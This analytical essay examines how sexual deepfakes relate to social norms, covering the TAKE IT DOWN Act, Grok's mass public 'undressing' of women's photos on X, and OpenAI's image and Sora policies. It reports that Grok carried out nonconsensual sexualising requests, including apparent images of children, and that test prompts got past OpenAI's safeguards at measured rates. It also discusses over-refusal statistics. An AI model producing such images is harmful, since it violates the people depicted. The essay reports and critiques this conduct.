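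Only 14 percent of respondents to the Crest survey knew about the legislation on deepfakes then in force. The rest could not have learned from that legislation what society disapproves of, as with the little-known Swiss adoption law. Crest ran the survey in April 2025, two months before Parliament passed a law against creating sexual deepfakes. More people may know about the new law, which carries penalties of up to two years in prison, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*.

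Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened after a much more prominent law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the US House of Representatives passed on 28 April 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week after the House vote, MrDeepfakes shut down, saying a critical service provider had withdrawn. The Act became law on 19 May.

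The researchers counted weekly posts on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the law and the shutdown, they used a method called synthetic control. For each section of a forum that hosted sexual deepfakes, they combined other pornographic sections of the same forum into a weighted average that closely followed its activity before the vote. The estimated effect in week *t* is then

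effect = *Y*ₜ − (*w*₁*X*₁ₜ + *w*₂*X*₂ₜ + …),

where *Y* is the number of posts in the deepfake section, each *X* is the number in a comparison section, and the weights *w* add up to 1. They then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the law had been aimed at that one. If the deepfake section departs from its predicted path more than all the others do, chance is a less likely explanation.

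| Section | Average extra posts per week after the vote | Rank | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request board on an anonymous forum | 3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Forum A, AI and other fakes | 737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Forum B, "Fakes" | 17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Forum B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

The *p* value is the rank divided by the number of sections, so the request board's *p* value could not have been below 0.1, however large the increase. The researchers read 1,000 of the board's opening posts and found that 86 percent asked for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

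The results give no evidence that the law and the shutdown reduced activity on these forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that they increased it, but this is less clear. The comparison sections held mostly ordinary pornography, so if AI tools got better or cheaper that spring, the deepfake sections would have grown faster anyway. On Forum A the growth began in March, before the House voted, perhaps because users expected the law or because British rules for websites took effect that month. Users moving from MrDeepfakes can explain only part of the rise. That site averaged fewer than 200 posts a week, reaching about 49,000 after years of operation, while Forum A alone gained 737 a week.

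A law is also least likely to deter forum users, because they are committed enough to join such a forum and many are anonymous. Medeiros and colleagues found that many knew about the regulations but weren't worried about them. They had little reason to worry, since Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence that the forums were taking anything down. In the Australian interviews, no perpetrator had faced legal consequences, and the police took no action when three victims tried to report the abuse. The Swedish law on file sharing shows that many casual users stop when they think they are likely to get caught. The forum study doesn't rule out a similar effect on casual users of these tools, such as a student who would have tried an app once.

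These studies also did not test whether a law changes norms, because none surveyed people both before and after the vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act about what they thought most others approved of.

### Did the practice become normal?

Callyane Desroches, who led the Crest research, says deepfakes are becoming "increasingly normalised" as the technology gets cheaper and more accessible. Asher Flynn, who led the Australian interviews, makes the narrower claim that creating and sharing sexual deepfakes is normal among some young men. "Normalised" can mean that more people do something, think others do it, or approve of it, and the evidence is different for each.

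More people probably make sexual deepfakes than in 2017, when hardly anyone knew how. They remain a small minority, and researchers have not repeated any survey question often enough to show how fast their number is growing. It is unknown whether people believe the practice is common, although 14 percent of respondents in the Crest survey had seen a sexual deepfake of someone they knew. The surveys show widespread condemnation and no reliable sign that it is weakening.

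The main alternative explanation is that a minority who already considered this kind of behavior acceptable gained a new tool. Seven of the ten perpetrators in the interviews had also abused real intimate images. In the Crest survey, people who accepted sexual deepfakes were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography and to hold views aligned with misogyny. Such views existed long before the apps. If this explanation is right, the tools mainly revealed an existing norm, as Napster may have done with copying music.

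Prior abuse of real images does not fully explain why the ten perpetrators made deepfakes. Three did not report abusing real images, and some said they were drawn in by curiosity about what the software could do. The man whose friends admired his skill had also shared real pictures of women. He said his friends congratulated him on a conquest when he shared those, but praised his craftsmanship when he shared fakes. So the tool may have created a new way to earn approval, even among men who were already willing to abuse images.

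The two explanations can both be true if norms differ between groups. In the toy model, β is the strength of people's response to what others seem to do. It could be close to zero among people who find sexual deepfakes repulsive and high in a group of friends who compete for laughs. An easier tool would then lead to slightly more deepfakes in most groups and many more in a few. National averages would hardly change, but a girl at one school might find that half the boys in her class had seen a fake nude of her.

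The interviews can't show how common such groups are. The ten perpetrators were aged 22 to 53, with an average age of 37, so the interviews are weak evidence about young men and include no schoolchildren. A better test would be to ask pupils at many schools, every year, what they think of someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate and what they think their friends would say. If the tools are changing norms, pupils' answers about their friends should become more lenient before their own views do, and mainly in schools where pupils have already seen such pictures.

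Until late 2025, most people were unlikely to see anyone make a sexual deepfake. Perpetrators used apps on their own phones and shared the results in private chats or on forums that outsiders rarely visited. This secrecy made the abuse harder to stop, but it also kept most people from thinking that everyone was doing it. In December 2025, users of X began publicly asking its chatbot, Grok, for sexual deepfakes.

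## Grok's public image editing on X, from December 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X by December 2025. xAI built Grok into X in December 2024. Anyone who tagged its account in a reply got a public answer in the same thread. A year later, large numbers of users began tagging Grok under photographs of women and asking it to edit them to show the women in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok's account posted the edited images publicly, often directly under the woman's own post.

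### The release and its partial reversal

xAI had been loosening Grok's limits for months. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that allowed full nudity, and throughout December more and more people asked the X account to undress someone, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a CNN report that Musk had complained at a meeting, before the wave began, about restrictions on Grok's images and videos. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. EU law also requires X to assess the risks of its own services, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok.

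On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, The Independent reports. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini and another that placed a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. Conger, Freedman and Thompson found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, about fourteen times as many.

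It is hard to say what caused the jump, because the new feature made editing easier, Musk's pictures advertised it, and users could see one another's requests, all within a few days. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to the day Musk posted his pictures, which suggests that the pictures contributed. But a new feature also takes a day or two to become known, so interest might have risen then anyway.

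| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation |
| 3 January | Musk says people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as people who upload it |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 January | X limits image generation through Grok's account to paying users |
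| 12 January | The British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | X blocks edits that put real people in revealing clothing; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| Early 2026 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation to illegal content |
| 2 December | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect |

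The 9 January limit restricted who could request images but left the permitted content unchanged. Verified users' share of Grok's images rose from 22 percent to virtually all of them, according to AI Forensics. The 14 January block covered altered photographs of real people everywhere, but newly generated pictures of that kind only where they are illegal, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports. After that, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction applied to Grok's own website, which people could use without logging in, according to CIR's *Grok’d*.

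### Everyone could see who asked and what they got

Making a sexual deepfake used to take four steps, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026): finding a tool, uploading a picture of the victim, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with one public reply, because the photograph was usually there already, the tool was part of the site, and its output appeared as a post.

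*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report by the European organisation AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that tagged Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter of them asked for an image. About 95 percent of all the posts were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post, so the original poster and their followers could see both the request and the result.

Such a thread gives people information from all three sources that Tankard and Paluck name, most directly from the behaviour of individuals. Each request showed somebody openly using Grok this way and gave others wording they could copy. The thread did not show the many people who saw the photograph and requested nothing. In the toy model, this would make *d* positive.

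People also saw reports of how common the practice was, many of them by critics. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day. An article like this condemns the practice but also tells readers that it is common. Meanwhile, X's head of product announced record engagement on the site without mentioning the pictures, and on 7 and 8 January Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's users and features.

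The official signals about acceptable use were contradictory. Grok's rules prohibited sexualising children, but it made sexualised pictures of children anyway, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Anyone who read the replies could see that Grok did what people asked. Musk's bikini picture presented the feature as a joke, which is also how several of the Australian perpetrators had excused their deepfakes. He had chosen to post a picture of himself, though, which didn't literally give anyone permission to undress a stranger.

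People could also object in the same threads. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on 5 January about a picture of herself. Someone using an undressing app alone would not see such a reply. Public output therefore makes a practice look common, but it also gives victims a chance to say publicly that it is wrong. The net effect on what people consider acceptable probably depends on how many victims dare to reply.

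### What the counts measured

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that researches online hate and disinformation. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The margin of sampling error is about 30,000 images either way.

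CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters far more. It covered anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual, whether or not they had consented. It would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini and the pictures of adult performers who, according to Indicator, asked Grok to undress them in their own photographs to get attention.

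The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, the estimate is less precise, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000 even if the AI judged every age correctly. Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000, but that figure is the middle of the range.

Conger and colleagues, reporting for the New York Times, used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those were sexual. They ran the models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and checked a selection by hand. At least 41 percent were probably sexualised images of women, which comes to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days. This estimate is lower than CCDH's, partly because it leaves out men and partly because the method was conservative.

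The three counts agree fairly well when converted to daily averages. CCDH's comes to about 273,000 images a day, the New York Times's to 200,000 and Oh's to 161,000. Indicator gives Oh's figure of 6,700 as a 24-hour total instead of an hourly one, which would make it about one-thirtieth of the New York Times's daily average.

Several weeks later, Fontana and colleagues studied the narrower question of how often users asked Grok for sexualised images of real people and got them. Between 19 February and 27 March, they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, using ten accounts that checked its replies page at random times. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these conversations, of which 50,041 could still be analysed. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for and received such an image. A human reviewer then confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the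 conversations analysed. Excluding 57 users who presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

| Source | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images with someone in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of 20,000 images |
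| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Images with someone in minimal attire | under 10% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok carried out | 2.94% to 3.05% of 50,041 conversations |

The table's figures of 65 percent and 3 percent aren't comparable, so they don't show that the share of sexualised images fell. Fontana and colleagues excluded pictures of invented women in swimsuits, which CCDH's figure includes, and counted conversations instead of images. Their reviewer rejected more than two in five of the cases the AI model had flagged, whereas the January estimates relied mostly on AI judgements. By February, only paying users could ask Grok's account for pictures. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether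 the abuse had increased or decreased, because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions.

The number of images almost certainly fell, since Conger and colleagues report far fewer after access was limited to paying users. The share of images that are abusive can't show this drop. If Grok made a tenth as many images and the abusive share stayed at 3 percent, the number of abusive images would still fall by nine tenths.

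AI Forensics' two figures are the most comparable, because both count people in minimal attire. The share fell from about half to under 10 percent before or just as X announced its block on revealing edits. The limit to paying users would have lowered the share only if those users requested fewer such pictures than others did. AI Forensics suspects that X had already added some safeguards. Paying users may also have made fewer such requests all along, or become more careful once their payment details could identify them. The brief doesn't describe how AI Forensics drew its second sample, so the two samples may differ in other ways.

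These figures don't show how many people stopped asking. Fontana and colleagues analysed only conversations in which Grok made an image, so requests that Grok ignored would not appear. Those requests matter most for a study of norms, because someone who keeps asking after the tool has stopped working evidently still thinks it is fine to ask in public.

### Copying, escalation and a few busy accounts

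CIR, an organisation that investigates online abuse, collected 1,625 requests for abusive images within one hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical. People could have copied requests they had seen work, but the similarity could also come from one user pasting the same request many times, or from the limited number of ways to ask for a bikini. CIR also found the requests by searching for keywords, which favours similar wording. To show imitation, researchers would have to follow an unusual request from one thread to the next, or find out whether people who had seen such requests then made their own.

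Some threads suggest that users encouraged one another. Bouchaud describes a post in which a young person shared a picture and asked Grok for a harmless change. Other users replied with requests that ranged from insulting costumes to an explicit sexual scene, and Grok carried out every request that Bouchaud lists. Bouchaud doesn't give the order of the requests, so we can't tell whether each user tried to outdo the last.

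In February and March, three quarters of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed combined at least two kinds of change, such as more revealing clothing and a different pose. Some users complained about the first result and asked for something more sexual. Fontana and colleagues call this incremental editing. People got the picture they wanted, often by asking for edits that looked innocent on their own, but this doesn't show that their requests became more extreme over the weeks.

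The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2 percent of those in the sample who had asked Grok for an image. Of these users, 170 accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. Counting each case as a different person would overstate the number of people involved by a factor of 1.8. The true overstatement is probably larger, because the sample missed many conversations and some users who appear in it once must have asked more often.

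These figures fit the earlier explanation that such tools mostly serve a minority who were already willing to abuse images. But 669 of the 839 users appear only once, and some of them may have been trying something they had seen others do. Many more casual users may also have taken part in early January, when Grok's account made pictures for free. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 people, but the report doesn't give the number who asked for sexual images.

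### The backlash

The ten-country survey of 2023 showed that most people knew little or nothing about sexual deepfakes, so before January 2026 they rarely heard anyone condemn them. Then, within two weeks, the French government called Grok's pictures "clearly illegal", Britain's regulator opened an investigation and two countries blocked the chatbot. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz, who co-sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, called many of the posts unacceptable, though he was encouraged by X's promise to take violations seriously.

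Condemnation on this scale could have strengthened the norm against sexual deepfakes by showing people that most others find them disgusting, much as the reaction to the 2022 abortion ruling probably changed people's idea of public opinion. People's own views had less room to change, since surveys before 2026 already showed strong disapproval. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) argues that society's view of such images has barely changed since they first appeared. If this reporter's judgement is right, the backlash showed people how widely others already shared an old norm.

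At least one person who made these pictures expected disapproval. On the messaging app Telegram, this user complained that people who used Grok under girls' posts would "destroy grok fakes", and wrote that it "should be done in private groups", according to Indicator. The user seems to have learned from the reaction that such pictures get people into trouble when others see them, which is a reason to hide them but not necessarily to stop making them. If many users drew that conclusion, the backlash would reduce visible abuse more than it reduced abuse overall.

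Much of the anger was also directed at Musk and X, and people can despise a company without thinking worse of its customers. Limiting image editing to paying users caused particular outrage, and Fedorczyk, a researcher at Oxford, writes in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* that it seemed to turn the abuse into a premium service. CIR found that multiple users instead blamed the victims, asking why a woman had posted a photograph of herself at all. News coverage in January was almost all condemnation, but anyone who spent those weeks on X would also have seen jokes, victim-blaming and Musk's celebrations.

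The backlash led to new rules or sped them up. The British government announced only after the Grok scandal that it would bring its 2025 law against creating sexual deepfakes into force. The EU's ban on nudification tools, which took effect on 2 December, covers AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

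Under that wording, a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini might be legal, although Grok became notorious for bikini pictures. Indicator similarly doubts that the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove them. AI Forensics argues that the law should look beyond sexually explicit images, because a picture that strips someone to a bikini, or removes a Muslim woman's hijab, can also humiliate the person shown. If the laws cover only sexually explicit images, people may take that as a sign that bikini pictures are acceptable.

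Punishment has been slower than condemnation. By 3 December the European Commission had not announced a decision on X. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, but by mid-October it had not issued even a provisional finding against X, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can't investigate the generation of illegal images on Grok's separate website, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover that, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters on findings that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people when users said the people had not consented. The day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still online in the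 EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

In Feldman and Nadler's file-sharing experiment, penalties influenced people's view of the consensus more than rules alone did. If the same is true here, the effect of January's outrage may fade unless somebody is punished.

None of the studies of Grok described here asked people what they thought of such pictures, or what they believed others thought, before or after the episode. It is therefore reasonable to guess either that the backlash strengthened the norm or that millions of public pictures weakened it. The Crest survey of England and Wales, conducted eight months before the wave, could serve as a baseline for personal attitudes. If Crest recorded who used X in 2025, researchers could repeat its questions word for word and compare the change among people who use X with the change among people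 who don't. The earlier surveys provide no baseline for what people thought most others approved of.

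## OpenAI's image and video generators

OpenAI relaxed its rules on AI pictures of real people nine months before users of X began asking Grok to undress women. OpenAI still prohibited sexual deepfakes, and its staff publicly explained why they thought looser rules were right. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later argued that a society can adapt to a technology only after people have used it. Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI videos, was a test of that argument, but the company closed it after less than seven months.

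### Looser rules for pictures

In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Its earlier image models, the DALL·E series, had safeguards meant to stop users from making any picture of a public figure. The new generator would draw an adult public figure unless the person had opted out, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which describes the model's risks and safeguards. It still refused to edit realistic pictures of children or to imitate living artists.

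Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave the reasons that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). OpenAI was moving away from refusing whole sensitive subjects and towards preventing "real-world harm". Jang argued that broad restrictions always feel safest to the people who write them, because they can easily imagine a cruel picture but rarely think about the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents. After each launch, staff also discovered good uses they had not thought of.

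OpenAI tested one layer of protection, in which the chatbot itself refuses a request, by running prompts with and without it. On prompts that outside testers wrote to get around the safeguards, adding the layer cut the rate of images that broke OpenAI's policy from 4.5 to 2.9 percent but raised the rate of wrongly refused requests from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. On prompts modelled on real use, it changed each rate by only 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI kept the layer. The tests measure how well the system followed the company's policy, not whether the policy was a good one.

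Jang also described refusals that sent an unintended message. The model used to refuse requests to make someone in a picture heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian. Jang was in effect treating a refusal as a signal of what OpenAI finds offensive. If users can read refusals this way, they can presumably also learn what OpenAI finds acceptable from what the model allows. Jang's post discusses only refusals, and the chatbot experiments described earlier did not test whether refusals or permissions change what users think other people approve of.

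### Should a developer decide?

Jang wrote that AI companies' employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Two reasons are that they don't know enough about how people will use a tool and that nobody chose them to decide. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, recalled that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, San Francisco's values seemed to be "pushed on the entire world". Willison was glad that more organisations could now make such models and that OpenAI was relaxing its rules.

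Competition weakens any one company's influence over norms, but it doesn't give the public control over them. A user whom one company refuses can go to another, so the most permissive company determines what people can make. The Decoder noted that competitors such as xAI already had fewer restrictions, which may have pressured OpenAI to loosen its own.

OpenAI also had to choose a default for people who had expressed no preference. With an opt-out list, anyone can generate images of a politician who has never heard of the list. In the same release, OpenAI refused to imitate living artists, even if they hadn't asked it to refuse. OpenAI employees chose both rules, though there are good arguments for each. Political satire, for example, is valuable, and politicians are unlikely to volunteer for it.

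Private individuals fit badly into this scheme. One reader asked Jang about opt-outs for "normal" people. The image generator could often draw a celebrity from a name alone, but a user would normally have to upload a photo to get a picture of a classmate. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited editing a picture of any real person without their explicit consent. In principle, this rule protected a classmate better than a politician, but it relied on the uploader's honesty.

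### The argument for adapting together

Altman argued for early release when he spoke to reporters at OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, a week after the company launched Sora 2, its second video model (Field, 2025, *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, The Verge). He expected other companies to offer equally good video models soon, many without OpenAI's safeguards. He also believed that people pay attention to OpenAI's technology only when they can use it, not when the company talks about it. OpenAI could therefore use its short lead to teach people that a realistic video may be fake. He called this "technological and societal co-evolution" and said, "I actually don't know anything else that works."

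Altman based this partly on experience. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building*, he recalled that people had dismissed talk of human-level AI for years and suddenly cared once ChatGPT was out. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, similarly argued that society should get used to AI video gradually, without a sudden shock after a research breakthrough. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system early and adjusting the system and its rules based on how people use it.

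If the argument is right, people who live with AI video should get better at doubting fakes and begin to agree on when it is acceptable to put someone else in a video. Researchers could check both predictions.

### Sora 2's first weeks

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an app that showed an endless feed of ten-second videos with sound. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a cautious start. People needed an invitation to join, so OpenAI could stage the release by number of users, whereas it had staged the release of its text model GPT-2 by publishing larger and larger versions. Users could not upload videos, or realistic photographs of people. Anyone who wanted to appear in videos could create a "cameo", an AI version of themselves, and choose who could use it. OpenAI tried to block videos of all other real people, including public figures, so its rules for video were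 stricter than its rules for pictures.

When OpenAI launched the Sora app, users could generate copyrighted characters unless the studios opted out. Within days the feed had videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal. The Motion Picture Association said that OpenAI, not the studios, was responsible for preventing infringement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*. Three days after the launch, Altman announced a switch to opt-in. In *Sora update #1*, he promised copyright owners detailed control over their characters, including the right to refuse altogether, and a share of the revenue if they took part.

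Altman told reporters that videos had "felt more different to images than people expected". The Decoder suspected instead that OpenAI had been testing how people would react if it made infringement normal. Film studios had recently sued the makers of other AI image and video generators, so OpenAI had good reason to expect complaints, but it may have underestimated how strong they would be.

The invitations did not slow Sora's growth as intended, and the app went to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. "We thought we could slow down the ramp; that didn't happen," Altman said. Staging a release gives a company time to see how people react before many more join, and OpenAI was rewriting its main copyright rule for Sora within three days.

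The most useful lesson came from people who had created cameos. Altman had expected them either to share their cameo with everyone or to keep it private. Many wanted to share it but not to appear in offensive videos, so OpenAI let them add written limits, such as no political commentary. This supports iterative deployment, because the company learned that people willing to appear in strangers' videos may still object to what they are shown saying. But OpenAI could probably have learned the same from a few hundred volunteers.

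### Whose complaints changed the rules

OpenAI's block on public figures did not stop users from making videos of dead ones, including the television host Fred Rogers, the rapper Tupac Shakur and the actor Robin Williams, MPR News (2025) reports. By 17 October OpenAI had paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr., after his daughter Bernice King objected to how users had depicted him. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a joint statement in which the company and King's estate recognised a free speech interest in depicting historical figures but gave families the final say. Bernice King said many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech".

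Three days later OpenAI issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. Sora had reproduced Cranston's face and voice without his consent, although OpenAI's policy had required consent from the start. OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its safeguards, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025).

| Who appears, or whose work | At launch | Later |
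|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Available unless the owner opted out | Owners decide, announced after three days |
| Living public figures | Blocked unless they made a cameo, though some got through | Stronger safeguards, announced after three weeks |
| Dead public figures | Users could depict many of them | Families or representatives could ask OpenAI to block them |
| People with a cameo | Chose who could use it | Could also limit what it said or did |
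| Private people without a cameo | No uploads of realistic photos of people | By March 2026, uploads allowed if the user stated that everyone shown had consented |

The studios, King's estate and the union all got what they wanted, or much of it, within three weeks. OpenAI may have been responding to legal risk as much as to a norm, because studios can sue over copyright and, as Bernice King pointed out, many American states let heirs control a dead person's likeness for up to 100 years. The changes also don't show what most people thought. Many users opposed them, and 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* describes their anger when the app began to refuse so many requests.

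Private individuals had no union or estate to speak for them. In November 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen sent Altman a letter demanding that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. The letter, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), cites a Business Insider report that users had made fetish videos of women who had shared their cameos. The videos showed the women pregnant, inflated or as giants, but not naked. In OpenAI's tests before the launch, its safeguards had stopped 98.4 percent of the sexual videos that testers tried to make with a real person's likeness. That figure covers only what the testers and graders counted as sexual, which might not have included a video of a fully clothed woman inflating.

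OpenAI did give these women some protection. By March 2026 they could choose a stricter setting that limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). They could also see and delete any video that used their cameo, including other people's drafts. But the same update let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos after stating that everyone shown had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter filters to those videos and always watermarked them when users shared them, but someone without a Sora account might never learn that a relative had claimed to have their consent. By then Mickey Mouse could appear only with a studio's permission, yet OpenAI accepted a user's word that a private person had agreed.

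### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, the day after it published those rules, and the product was gone by 26 April. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), OpenAI said that Sora used a great deal of computing power and that it wanted to concentrate on fewer products. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites an estimate by Forbes that the videos cost $15 million a day to make. Public Citizen had demanded that OpenAI stop offering Sora, but the closure came more than four months after that demand, apparently because of the cost.

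The closure also ended the most promising attempt to settle the copyright dispute. Disney had agreed to license Mickey Mouse, Cinderella and other characters for use on Sora and to invest in OpenAI, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports. The deal could have given users a legal alternative to unlicensed use, as Spotify did with music.

Sora may return as a professional tool. In October 2026, OpenAI was negotiating to hand it to a start-up founded by Peebles, the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and a former Dropbox executive, but the two sides had not agreed on terms, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information.

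OpenAI's image generator has outlived its video app. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says OpenAI's policies prohibit sexual, political and otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports that test prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images succeeded about 0.5 percent of the time with one of OpenAI's two new models and about 1 percent with the other. Neither document mentions the opt-out for public figures, so it is unclear whether it still exists.

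### Did anyone adapt?

OpenAI adapted, since it changed its rules several times in three weeks. It is much harder to tell whether the public adapted, because none of the accounts of Sora described here includes a survey of what people believed or approved of before and after the launch.

Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, thinks Sora did lasting damage. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI "normalized" a world in which people are unsure whether they are seeing comedy or footage of a war. This is one campaigner's judgement, but the result he describes is close to what Altman hoped for, which was that people would know a video might be fake.

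To find out who is right, researchers would have to show people both real and fake videos. Let *H* be the share of fakes that people call fake, and *F* the share of real videos that they call fake. If people have learned to tell the two apart, *H* − *F* should grow. If they have only become more suspicious, *H* and *F* will rise together. These figures are invented:

| | Fakes called fake (*H*) | Real videos called fake (*F*) | *H* − *F* |
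|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| After, if people learned to tell them apart | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| After, if people only became more suspicious | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

In the last row, people catch twice as many fakes as before, but they also reject four times as many real videos as fake, which would benefit a politician filmed taking a bribe. The test should use videos from several generators, because people may learn to look for Sora's watermark and miss fakes without one. Public Citizen's letter cites a report that free online tools could remove the watermark in under four minutes.

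Zhu and Molnar found that people who often used AI for their own written messages were no more suspicious of other people's messages than anyone else was. If video is similar, people who make fakes of their friends may learn little about spotting fakes made by strangers. Video could differ, though, because a fake of a famous person doing something absurd makes the use of AI obvious, whereas an AI-written thank-you note does not.

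On consent, the written limits for cameos are the best evidence for Altman's argument. They show that people who tried the tool worked out how they wanted their own likenesses used, but not that anyone became more reluctant to make a video of a person who had not agreed. Consent was also hard to see from outside the app. According to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, videos of the boxer and influencer Jake Paul drew more than a billion views in six days. Paul had given permission and was an investor in OpenAI, but someone who came across a clip on another site would see only a celebrity whom strangers had put in a ridiculous situation. That viewer could learn that deepfakes of celebrities are common without learning that Paul had agreed.

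OpenAI could have tested Altman's argument by inviting a random half of the people who asked to join, and questioning everyone before the launch and again a few months later. It could have asked whether it is wrong to make a harmless video of a friend without asking, and whether most people would think so. If the invited group became stricter about asking first, or came to agree with one another more, that would have supported Altman's argument. If they came to believe that most people don't mind, and made more videos without asking, that would have counted against it. The uninvited half would still have seen Sora videos elsewhere, so the comparison would have shown the effect of using the app but missed much of the effect of watching its videos.

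### If OpenAI had held Sora back

A defender of early release can reply that holding a tool back also shapes norms, because it lets less careful companies decide how people first encounter the technology. Face search partly supports this argument, since the public debate about it began with products whose makers had not asked anyone's permission. OpenAI's cameos at least introduced many people to AI video through a system that asked for consent.

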